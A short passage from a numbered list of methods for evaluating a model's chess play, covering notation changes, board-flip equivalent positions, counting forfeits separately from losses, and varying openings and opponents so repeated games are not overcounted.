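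5. Change the notation, for example from a FEN line to a drawn board, and see whether the legal rate or the quality among legal moves falls. Equivalent positions are useful as well. In chess, flipping the board from top to bottom and swapping the colours (along with the side to move and the castling rights) gives the same problem, so the model should choose the matching move.
6. Play full games and count forfeits separately from losses on the board. Include a random legal player among the opponents, and start from varied positions. Two players that choose their moves with little randomness may otherwise repeat almost the same game, so that 16 draws count for little more than one.
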